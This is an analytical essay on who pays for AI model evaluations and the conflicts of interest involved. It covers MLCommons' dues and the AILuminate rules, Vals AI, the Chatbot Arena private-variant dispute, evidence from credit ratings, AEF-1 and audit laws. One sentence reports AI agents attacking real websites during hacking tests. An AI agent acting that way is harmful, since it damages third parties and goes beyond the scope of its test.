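Organisations sell access in three main ways. Members of a consortium pay annual dues to build a test together, and usually get a say in its design. Subscribers pay for data or rankings that a company has already produced. Customers buy private test runs, in which an evaluator tests a model or product of their choice and gives the results only to them.

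Many sellers combine more than one way of charging for access. LDBC's *Becoming a member*, from a council that maintains database benchmarks, lists dues of £2,200 a year for a commercial company, plus £2,000 for each result the council audits. A sponsor pays £8,800 and gets its audits free, so sponsorship is cheaper for a company that needs at least four audits a year. STAC (2025), a benchmark organisation for the financial industry, lists an annual fee of $14,200, which includes one test harness. AIMultiple publishes its rankings of AI and software products for free but charges for the scores on each task and for the run logs, which a sceptical reader would need to check a ranking.

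### How MLCommons raises its money

MLCommons is a consortium of more than 125 companies, universities and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, including AILuminate, which grades the safety of chatbots. Members' dues and sponsors' contributions pay for its work. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes it as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups. Because competitors who cooperate can face antitrust lawsuits, MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US authorities. According to a notice in the Federal Register, these reports can limit a successful plaintiff to the damages it actually suffered.

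The fees below come from MLCommons' *Get Involved*.

| Type of member | Annual dues | Joining fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Large nonprofit or government body | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Smaller or recently founded nonprofit or government body | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
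| University faculty member | Free | None | Yes, after six months |
| Individual, or organisation with fewer than ten employees | Free | None | None listed |

These rates may be out of date. The list includes a notice that fees would rise on 1 June 2025, but it is unclear whether the rates shown are the old or new ones. MLCommons' *Join Our Community* earlier listed a fee of $75,000 for a large company, so the $90,000 may already include the increase.

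A large charity or government agency pays as much as a large company but cannot vote. Companies and academics therefore hold the votes, while regulators and most civil-society groups, who may rely on the results, do not. They can still influence AILuminate because non-members can join the working group that develops it. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have taken part alongside people from universities, RAND and the nonprofit SaferAI.

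### What users of AILuminate can see and publish

AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of single prompts across 12 hazard categories, including requests for help building explosives or committing suicide. A set of AI models then classifies each answer as acceptable or "violating". *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0 as an industry standard.

The chatbot receives one of five grades. "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers, or fewer than 12 of the 12,000 in an official test. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference drawn from the safest openly available small models. "Good" means having between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. If the reference gave 240 violating answers, a chatbot with 360 would still be "Good". An industry body has defined acceptable safety largely by what the industry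 already achieves. That makes sense for comparing products, but a regulator might want a fixed limit.

MLCommons offers the test in four versions, as MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out.

| Version | Prompts | Access to prompts | Scoring model | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1,200 | Anyone | Open | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Through MLCommons' service | Private | No |
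| Official | 12,000 | Hidden | Private | Yes |

*Technical Users* describes the demonstration prompts as a sample of the official test, but MLCommons described them as part of the practice set when it released them. The MLCommons description seems more likely, since the official prompts are meant to stay hidden. MLCommons designed the two sets to be statistically equivalent, so a developer can estimate its grade before taking the official test. MLCommons lists no price for an official test and asks interested developers to fill in a form.

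After an official test, the developer gets a report of its chatbot's grades but no list of the prompts the chatbot failed. MLCommons also keeps the official scoring model private and does not share that model's training data, even with members or subscribers. A developer with access to the scoring model could run its chatbot against it repeatedly and adjust the answers until they passed. Dues give members influence over the organisation and a way to take part in its benchmarks, but not access to the hidden material.

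Keeping the prompts secret still depends partly on trust. In an official test, MLCommons sends them to a chatbot running on servers that the vendor or a hosting company may control. MLCommons warns against recording the prompts because of the risk of contamination.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the demonstration or practice versions, and also forbid comparisons with other organisations' benchmarks. The publication ban stops a company from practising on the available prompts and advertising the score, but it also covers a university researcher who runs the free demonstration prompts on a chatbot and finds serious failures. The prompts have an open licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them, so the researcher might be able to publish without using the AILuminate name, though the guidelines as written forbid that too. A narrower rule could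 stop companies from advertising their practice scores while letting outsiders publish findings clearly labelled as unofficial.

MLCommons names fewer products in tests that are still in development. Its draft benchmark of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, focused on models that anyone can download, and MLCommons removed their names from the report. That is fair to developers while the method is unproven, but buyers cannot use the results to choose between products.

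### What sponsors received

For the first public AILuminate results, MLCommons chose the developers that most interested the public and worked with each to select one advanced model and one cheaper model. It also offered to include its sponsors. A company could therefore get its chatbot into a prominent safety comparison by giving money, or stay out if it expected a poor grade. A little-known developer that could not afford sponsorship was less likely to appear.

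The offer is not evidence that sponsors received better grades. MLCommons scored the systems automatically against the same standard, so a sponsor would have had to interfere with that process to change its grade. But sponsorship could affect which products were included. With only about 13 systems in the results, adding or leaving out a few could change how a product looked beside its rivals. Marking the systems that entered through sponsorship would let readers take this into account.

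MLCommons has a broader answer to concerns about conflicts of interest. Its directors owe legal duties to the organisation, it develops tests through an open process, and several outside firms write the prompts. This last safeguard is useful because no single developer controls the questions. MLCommons also argues that developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. That is harder to accept, because a good grade can help sell a product now, and developers have put considerable effort into doing well on other public rankings.

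### Companies that sell evaluations

Vals AI, a company founded in 2024, tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. Its co-founder Krishnan (2026) reported in *Series A* that revenue had grown to eight times its total for 2025. Its staff grew from eight to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC. Demand for paid evaluation has clearly grown, although the company's announcement gives no revenue figure in dollars. The investors will expect that growth to continue.

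Vals AI's *Methodology* describes three sets of data for most of its private benchmarks. Vals AI publishes a small sample, licenses a larger private set to companies for their own testing, and never releases the set it uses for its published scores. It also provides statistical evidence that results on the licensed set match those on the unreleased one. Developers with a licence can therefore practise on many questions similar to those in the test, while others have only the sample. If practice raises scores, paying for a licence gives a developer an advantage in the public ranking as well as information.

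Model developers pay Vals AI for testing, according to Inc. Russia. In Cadena 3's *Vals, respaldada por Andreessen Horowitz, busca ser el estándar*, Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. But the College Board has so many students that it can risk upsetting one, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator that lost one could lose a large share of its income. The company's main investor prefers to compare it to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P, which also earn much of their money from the borrowers they rate (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Investing in Vals*).

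Arena, formerly LMArena, publishes free rankings based on votes by the public and sells private evaluations. Artificial Analysis also owes much of its standing to public leaderboards and published methods, according to *Vals AI Independent Evaluation Lab*, a note from Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Sacra's *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations* argues that free rankings persuade business customers that the private tests are worth buying. The public then gets useful information for free, as long as publishing it helps bring in customers. A company that makes money this way has more reason to build benchmarks for law and finance, where customers have money, than for harms to people who will never buy an evaluation. Vals AI has announced early work on mental health, so this incentive has not entirely determined what it tests.

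An evaluator can have a further conflict if it also sells training data. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, which ranked models on its own leaderboard while OpenAI and Cohere were its customers. The post simulates two such companies. GPT-4o plays the experts at one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the experts at the other. Each company wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. Both simulated companies then judged both trained models' replies to 805 new questions.

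As judges, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. The results differed even though neither judge had leaked any test questions. The experiment used language models in place of human experts, and humans may favour familiar answers less strongly. Still, it gives buyers a reason to ask whether an evaluator has also supplied training data to the companies it ranks. The post suggests that evaluators publicly disclose such financial interests.

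### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of unequal access concerns Arena's original leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a project by researchers at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks competitors in sports. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

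P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B stand for the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models less often than its commercial rivals. They disclosed this interest.

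*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena at once. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Arena did not publish the scores of variants that a company kept private, so the company could test many and release the one that scored highest.

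Picking the best of several scores tends to produce a flattering result even when the variants are identical, because some get lucky with the voters. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

μ + kσ

where k is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The advantage therefore depends on σ, the spread between variants, as well as on their number. Singh and colleagues give two estimates from simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

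In a further test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Developers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google received 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small company Reka. A developer that ran its own model received every prompt users sent to the model, while one whose model ran on another company's service might have to ask Arena for the data and receive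 only 20% of it.

Such data could help a developer train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

Arena disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* stated that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. It estimated that private testing gave an advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes would soon remove it. Arena also noted that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain there might not carry over to the public ranking. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objected that the 100-point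 figure came from an arbitrary choice of spread.

The formula helps explain why the estimates differ so much. An 11-point gain from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what random voting would produce among identical models. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies about 27 points, which is plausible only if the variants really differ. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences between variants. Arena regards finding the version that users prefer as a useful service, which it is for the developer. But the ranking that readers see still favors a company that can try 27 versions over an equally good company that can try only one. The winning version may also be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better at other work.

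Meta had already submitted a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Willison, a programmer, later criticised Arena's reply to the paper for not addressing the practice of choosing the best of many private scores.

Arena later changed some of its rules. In its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), it states openly that every provider may test several variants. If a score is based on votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy also lists the models that Arena has retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had effectively removed without notice, compared with 47 that it had officially listed as retired.

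The policy did not adopt their two strongest proposals, which were to limit the number of private variants (they suggested three at a time) and to publish every score permanently. Arena still gives the results of unreleased models only to their developers, who also receive users' conversations. Arena now sells private evaluations, so it could also lose customers if it published every result.

### Why losing members raises the price

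Membership and subscription fees have to cover costs that barely change with the number of payers. Suppose a test costs $3 million a year to maintain. With 30 members, each pays $100,000. If ten leave, the remaining 20 must each pay $150,000 for the same test. Some of them may value it at only $120,000 and leave too. If five leave, the other 15 must each pay $200,000.

When members join, each member's share of the costs falls, so a growing consortium can cut its fees or build more tests. Dues also arrive every year without a new grant application, which suits work such as replacing worn-out test items. With MLCommons' joining fee, a large company pays $180,000 in its first year at the listed rates, so it has little reason to join just for the year in which it wants a result. But annual dues are $90,000, so a $3 million test would take a year's dues from 34 large companies. If several of those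 companies disliked a result, they could threaten the budget by leaving together.

A high fee does little to keep test items secret. The organisations most willing to pay are often developers, who also have the strongest reason to train on the items. MLCommons and Vals AI protect their official items by withholding them even from paying customers. Fees can pay for that protection, but taxpayers or donors could fund it too.

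### Can tiered prices bring in those who cannot pay?

Charging small members a lower fee can reduce the exclusion that comes with a club good. Suppose the consortium in the invented example, now down to 20 large members, also admits 20 small ones that can afford only $20,000 each. The small members contribute $400,000 in total, which lowers each large member's fee from $150,000 to $130,000. Both groups gain, as long as the large members don't find a way to pay the lower fee.

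MLCommons already uses tiers, and its free places for academics answer much of the objection that membership shuts out research. But its tiers depend on the number of employees, not revenue or country. A company that hires its tenth employee goes from paying nothing to $36,000 in its first year, and a 15-person company in Kenya would pay the same as a 400-person company in California. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, adjusts its fees for revenue, type of organisation and location. As of July 2024, its annual fees included $1,905 for a small company in India, $7,900 for an American nonprofit and €59,500 for a large company in France.

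A scale like that would cost MLCommons little if few small companies in poorer countries currently pay the full rate. It would not give those companies equal influence. In the invented example, the 20 large members still supply 87% of the money, and the test would still end if they left. Small members also need staff with time to attend working groups, and money for computing to run the practice tests.

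Low-cost membership is also of limited use if the test does not cover a member's language. AILuminate started in English and added French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. MLCommons has partnered with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the Indian technology association NASSCOM to extend its work in Asia. The Singapore partnership had produced trial scores for Chinese-language models by May 2025, according to MLCommons (2025).

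## What happens when the tested company pays the tester?

Under developer-pays funding, the company that built an AI model chooses an outside evaluator and pays for the test. Companies buy financial audits in much the same way. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for a grant or recruit members, but the company paying it has a strong interest in the result.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, systems and staff. Anthropic's first is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Both developers choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, has warned that evaluators' contracts with the companies they test can create a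 conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)).

### The case for letting developers pay

It seems fair for developers to pay for testing, since they create the risk and earn money from the product. If taxpayers pay instead, people who never use AI subsidise those who do, and developers have less reason to consider how much testing a risky model will need.

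A developer can also pay quickly. CAISI was still waiting for its 2027 budget six weeks into the fiscal year, while a company can sign a contract as soon as a model is ready. Donations have helped, but Tech Policy Press describes them as unpredictable and too small to support large-scale evaluation. Scale AI, which sells evaluations, argued that without private testers the government would have to build its own facilities, which would be slow and very expensive.

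Deep access usually requires a contract in any case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the agreement cover access rights, the handling of confidential information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. The agreement can also specify which devices the evaluators use, who checks their backgrounds and what happens to their notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors examine a model's internal workings and training, see how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff.

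But a contract for access doesn't have to include a fee. METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments and still tests unreleased models. The need for access is therefore a good reason to have a detailed agreement, but a weaker reason for the evaluator to depend on the developer's money.

Paying the tester causes the least trouble when the developer wants private advice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm a company's internal findings, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. A developer looking for faults has good reason to hire the most demanding tester. The conflict of interest becomes more serious when the developer also wants to use the report to reassure customers or regulators.

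Other funders have interests too. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many evaluators share donors with groups that campaign for more evaluation. He would prefer for-profit evaluators with fewer ties to that movement. But he wants governments and civil society groups to hire them, so his argument supports commercial testing more than payment by developers.

### How bias can enter without fraud

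Developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator can therefore do honest work and still contribute to a misleading picture. Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, itself an AI evaluation company.

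A developer that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. If three competent evaluators would judge the same model slightly differently, the most favourable judgement will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, by the same formula as for the best of several Chatbot Arena scores. A developer usually can't see three finished reports before choosing, but it can learn which evaluators tend to be strict and favour the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

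Developers can also choose which results to share. Under Scale AI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, a developer could pay for a test and then decide whether to share the results with the institute. If developers shared only good results, officials would get too favourable an impression even if every test were accurate.

Repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient. Suppose, as an invented example, that it earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is

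0.2 × 5 × $1 million = $1 million

That equals a year's fee. But an evaluator also has a reputation to protect, because a favourable report from a tester known to be lenient is worth little. Reputation discourages leniency only if outsiders can recognise it, which is hard when they cannot see the model or the tests.

A narrow scope can be just as misleading. An evaluator hired to test a chatbot's answers in English may correctly report few failures, but the same model could behave dangerously as an agent with access to a company's files. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. A company advertising its products has a reason to describe the result more broadly.

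Short deadlines tend to make models look safer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that SecureBio narrowed its work and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. AISI found that tests with low computing budgets can understate a model's abilities, and short deadlines might have a similar effect. An evaluator with four days can make fewer attempts and has less time to improve its tools, so it may miss an ability that a longer test would have found.

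Financial ties outside the test can also create conflicts of interest. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damaging report from its evaluators could hurt another part of the firm. Owning shares in the tested developer would create a more direct conflict, because a bad result could reduce their value. The tester's staff may also hope to work for the developer later.

These pressures can also favour an alarming report. Leicht notes that developers can benefit from dramatic findings about a model's abilities, since a model capable of sophisticated hacking also sounds powerful. A developer might therefore welcome a high score for dangerous abilities but prefer a low estimate of how often the released product misbehaves.

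### Evidence from credit ratings

Researchers have studied paid ratings in finance for much longer. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers.

This four-year gap allowed Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. Changes in the economy or in a company's finances should affect both agencies' ratings, so Moody's provides a benchmark for S&P. The basic comparison is

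effect of the switch = (S&P after − S&P before) − (Moody's after − Moody's before)

Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, and it reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

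The journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), reports that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain from a good rating. This is the strongest reason to blame the conflict of interest, because if S&P had simply relaxed its standards in 1974, ratings should have risen for all kinds of bonds.

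The study covers one agency's decision in the 1970s, and a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. S&P might have been too strict before the switch, or issuers might have given it better information once they became customers. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) offers some evidence against the second explanation. Companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they did not default less often. If the agency had rated them higher because it had learned of hidden strengths, they should have defaulted less.

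Mählmann considers two more likely explanations. Companies may learn how to influence the rating through the information they supply, or they may pressure an agency that wants to keep their business. Either could happen in AI testing. A developer that hires the same evaluator for every release will learn what the evaluator looks for, and can prepare for that without making the model safer in other ways.

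Ownership also seems to matter. Two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. This pattern could appear without anyone telling an analyst to change a rating, but the study cannot show what happened inside the agency.

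The Progressive Policy Institute (2020), an American think tank, defends payment by issuers, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years, even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that the ratings ranked securities sensibly, but they could still have been too generous overall. If an AI evaluator exaggerated every model's safety by the same amount, buyers could still use its scores to compare models, but a regulator could not use them to decide whether any model was safe enough.

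Charging investors does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. A company that wants to use an AI product could similarly gain from a favourable result, and so prefer an evaluator that will approve the product.

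### How far the comparison carries over to AI testing

Jiang and colleagues attribute the rise in S&P's ratings to the bargaining power issuers gained when they began paying S&P. If that explanation is right, evaluators of frontier models could face more pressure than S&P did. They have few other possible clients, so developers have more bargaining power than most bond issuers.

It is also harder to find out later whether an AI evaluator was too lenient than whether a credit rating agency was. Investors eventually learn whether a borrower repaid its debt, and researchers can compare thousands of these outcomes with the original ratings. But serious misuse of a model may be rare or go undetected. A developer may also change its safeguards after the test, which makes it unclear whether the evaluator should have caught a later failure.

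Other researchers can repeat some AI tests once a model is public, so they can find an inflated benchmark score more easily than an outsider in the 1970s could have rechecked an analyst's judgement of a company. This helps less with internal models or a developer's safety procedures, which outsiders cannot inspect.

The bond studies therefore give good reason to expect some leniency when developers pay, especially with large contracts and long relationships. They don't provide an estimate of its size for AI testing, because twenty per cent of a bond-rating category has no equivalent in a test of hacking ability. Nobody has yet compared paid and unpaid evaluators of the same AI model as Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P.

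### Which of these problems do the AI Evaluator Forum's rules solve?

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators founded and chaired by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a voluntary standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires that the tested developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. It also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, compared with SecureBio's four days on GPT-6 Astra.

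The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, sets stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. These evaluators should not accept payment or rewards that depend on their findings. Their organisations should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies or do other significant business with them. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products appears to conflict with the condition on other business, depending on what counts as significant.

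The table below compares these rules with the ways in which bias can enter.

| Source of bias | Rule in AEF-1 or the open letter | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Use several evaluators with different expertise | The developer may choose all of them |
| Repeat business | No reward that depends on findings | A critical report may cost the evaluator its next contract |
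| Narrow scope | Disclose methods, access and terms | The developer may still restrict the test |
| Short deadline | At least 20 business days are often necessary | The developer may offer fewer |
| Ownership | No control by the tested developer | A rival developer may own a stake |
| Jobs | Disclose current work for the developer or its direct competitors | Staff may have just left a developer or be discussing a job there |

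The ban on contingent pay rules out a bonus for a good result, but it cannot easily prevent an unspoken expectation that a helpful evaluator will be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 also fails to address future access, which matters even to evaluators that receive no fee. METR has acknowledged, in remarks quoted by NPR, that its access to unreleased models and its free computing encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

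AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which the correct answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the job talks, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure, but the question did not require it. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

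Another gap is that a competitor of the tested company may own part of the tester. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. The financial incentive could then favour a harsh report on OpenAI, although there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

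Other fields have simple rules that could fill some of these gaps. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose within the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. On American panels that write heart-disease guidelines, members with relevant company ties may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with a pending job offer explain technical details but not score the results or write the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

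Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for developers, so strict rules on past jobs would exclude many qualified evaluators. Personal and financial ties also connect the evaluators themselves. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, describes overlapping staff, board members and funders among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Banning every tie could leave too few qualified evaluators, so disclosure combined with recusal seems more practical for past jobs. Letting evaluators negotiate a job with a company they are testing is harder to justify.

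A paid evaluator can also limit its own freedom to adjust a result. UMass Chan Medical School offers a fee-based assessment in which assessors fix the clinical scenarios, expected answers and scoring criteria before they review a system's output. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. These rules make it harder to lower the pass mark after a disappointing result, but they do not remove the incentive to write an easier test for a regular customer.

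### Illinois will require an annual audit

The tests that developers have paid for so far have mostly been voluntary. Illinois will change that with SB 315, enacted in July 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law requires large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo an annual independent audit by qualified professionals that covers their assessments of catastrophic risk.

A legal duty to be audited improves the auditor's position in one respect. Today a developer that dislikes a report can stop commissioning audits, but under a mandate it would still need one the following year and could at most switch auditors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers currently "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

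How independent the Illinois audits are in practice will depend on who selects the auditor, who pays and how strictly the state interprets "independent". If each developer hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, developers will still have an incentive to shop around, and auditors will still have an incentive to protect repeat business. A mandate could even increase the pressure for leniency, because a developer that needs a satisfactory audit to comply with the law has more to lose from a bad one. Fazeli's study of Egan-Jones suggests that ratings become more prone to inflation when regulation depends on them.

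Several other laws and bills give public officials a larger role in deciding who may do the evaluations. They call an approved outside evaluator an "independent verification organisation".

| Law or bill | Who approves the evaluators | Must developers use them? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted in September 2026 | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted in May 2026 | The state selects up to five for a pilot programme | The law creates a pilot |
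| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 | The US Commerce Department would license them | Large frontier developers would, every six months |

An agency that approves evaluators can exclude those who are unqualified or have disqualifying ties. But a developer that can choose among ten approved evaluators can still hire the most lenient one. To address this, the agency would have to assign the evaluator or review the quality of completed evaluations.

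An auditor on a one-year contract has to worry about renewal every year, but Mählmann's results suggest that a long relationship can lead to favourable treatment. A fixed term of several years without renewal would reduce both problems, since the developer could neither dismiss the auditor for a bad report nor reward it with another term. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends rotation, to keep evaluators from becoming too close to the companies they assess. Each new auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems, so very short terms would waste money.

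### When several developers use the same contractor

Evaluators also make honest mistakes, and a shared contractor can spread one mistake across several developers. Realistic test environments are expensive to build, so a contractor has good reason to reuse one for each client. If the software records failures incorrectly or does not properly isolate the model from the internet, every client's test may have the same fault. The consequences can go beyond a wrong score. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites while developers or evaluators were testing the agents' hacking abilities.

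Suppose three developers each face a 5% chance of a faulty test in a given year. If they use three separate contractors whose faults are unrelated, the chance that all three tests are faulty is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three developers rely on one contractor's software, it is 1 in 20. The average number of faulty tests is the same in both cases, but the shared contractor makes a failure across the group far more likely. Such a failure may also be harder to notice, because the three sets of results can agree and still be wrong.

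Sharing a contractor does have advantages, because the contractor gains experience with several models and can correct a fault for all its clients at once. Developers' contracts should therefore require it to tell every affected client promptly, even if the fault first appeared in another company's confidential test. A second evaluator with separately built tools could check the most important results. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also calls for several evaluation organisations at each developer, though this would help little if they all used the same software.

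Efforts to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on a single client. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to entire firms, each would depend on one developer for all its embedded work and could lose that work after a critical report. If it applied only to individual staff, a firm could serve several developers with separate teams, although those teams could still use the same faulty software at different clients.

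## Can a pooled fund separate the payer from the tester?

A pooled fund collects money from several payers and gives it to a separate body that chooses the evaluators. Developers can still pay for testing their models, but they no longer hire the tester or decide whether it gets more work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who should pay the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed.

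Researchers have proposed at least three designs for such a fund. The best evidence on whether central payment makes testers more honest comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Indian factories.

### How the money would move

Kalkar and colleagues describe the process in the most detail. A law would require AI companies to pay an evaluation fee to a fund administrator, which would hire the evaluators. The fee would reflect how much testing a company is likely to need, based on factors such as how many model families it has and how much they have changed. Companies would pay in advance, because a developer that paid afterwards could dispute the bill or delay payment if it disliked the report.

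Neither AI companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

When a model needed testing, qualified evaluators would each submit a plan and a price. A committee would reject plans that fell short on technical quality, security or expertise, and only then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators were suitable, the committee would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose the replacement.

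The administrator would pay in instalments, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered the final report. To be paid, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its approved plan. Payment would not depend on the findings, so the administrator would not need to see them. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result. They would also get none for finding more faults, because such a bonus could tempt them to exaggerate.

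Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could block a repeat test.

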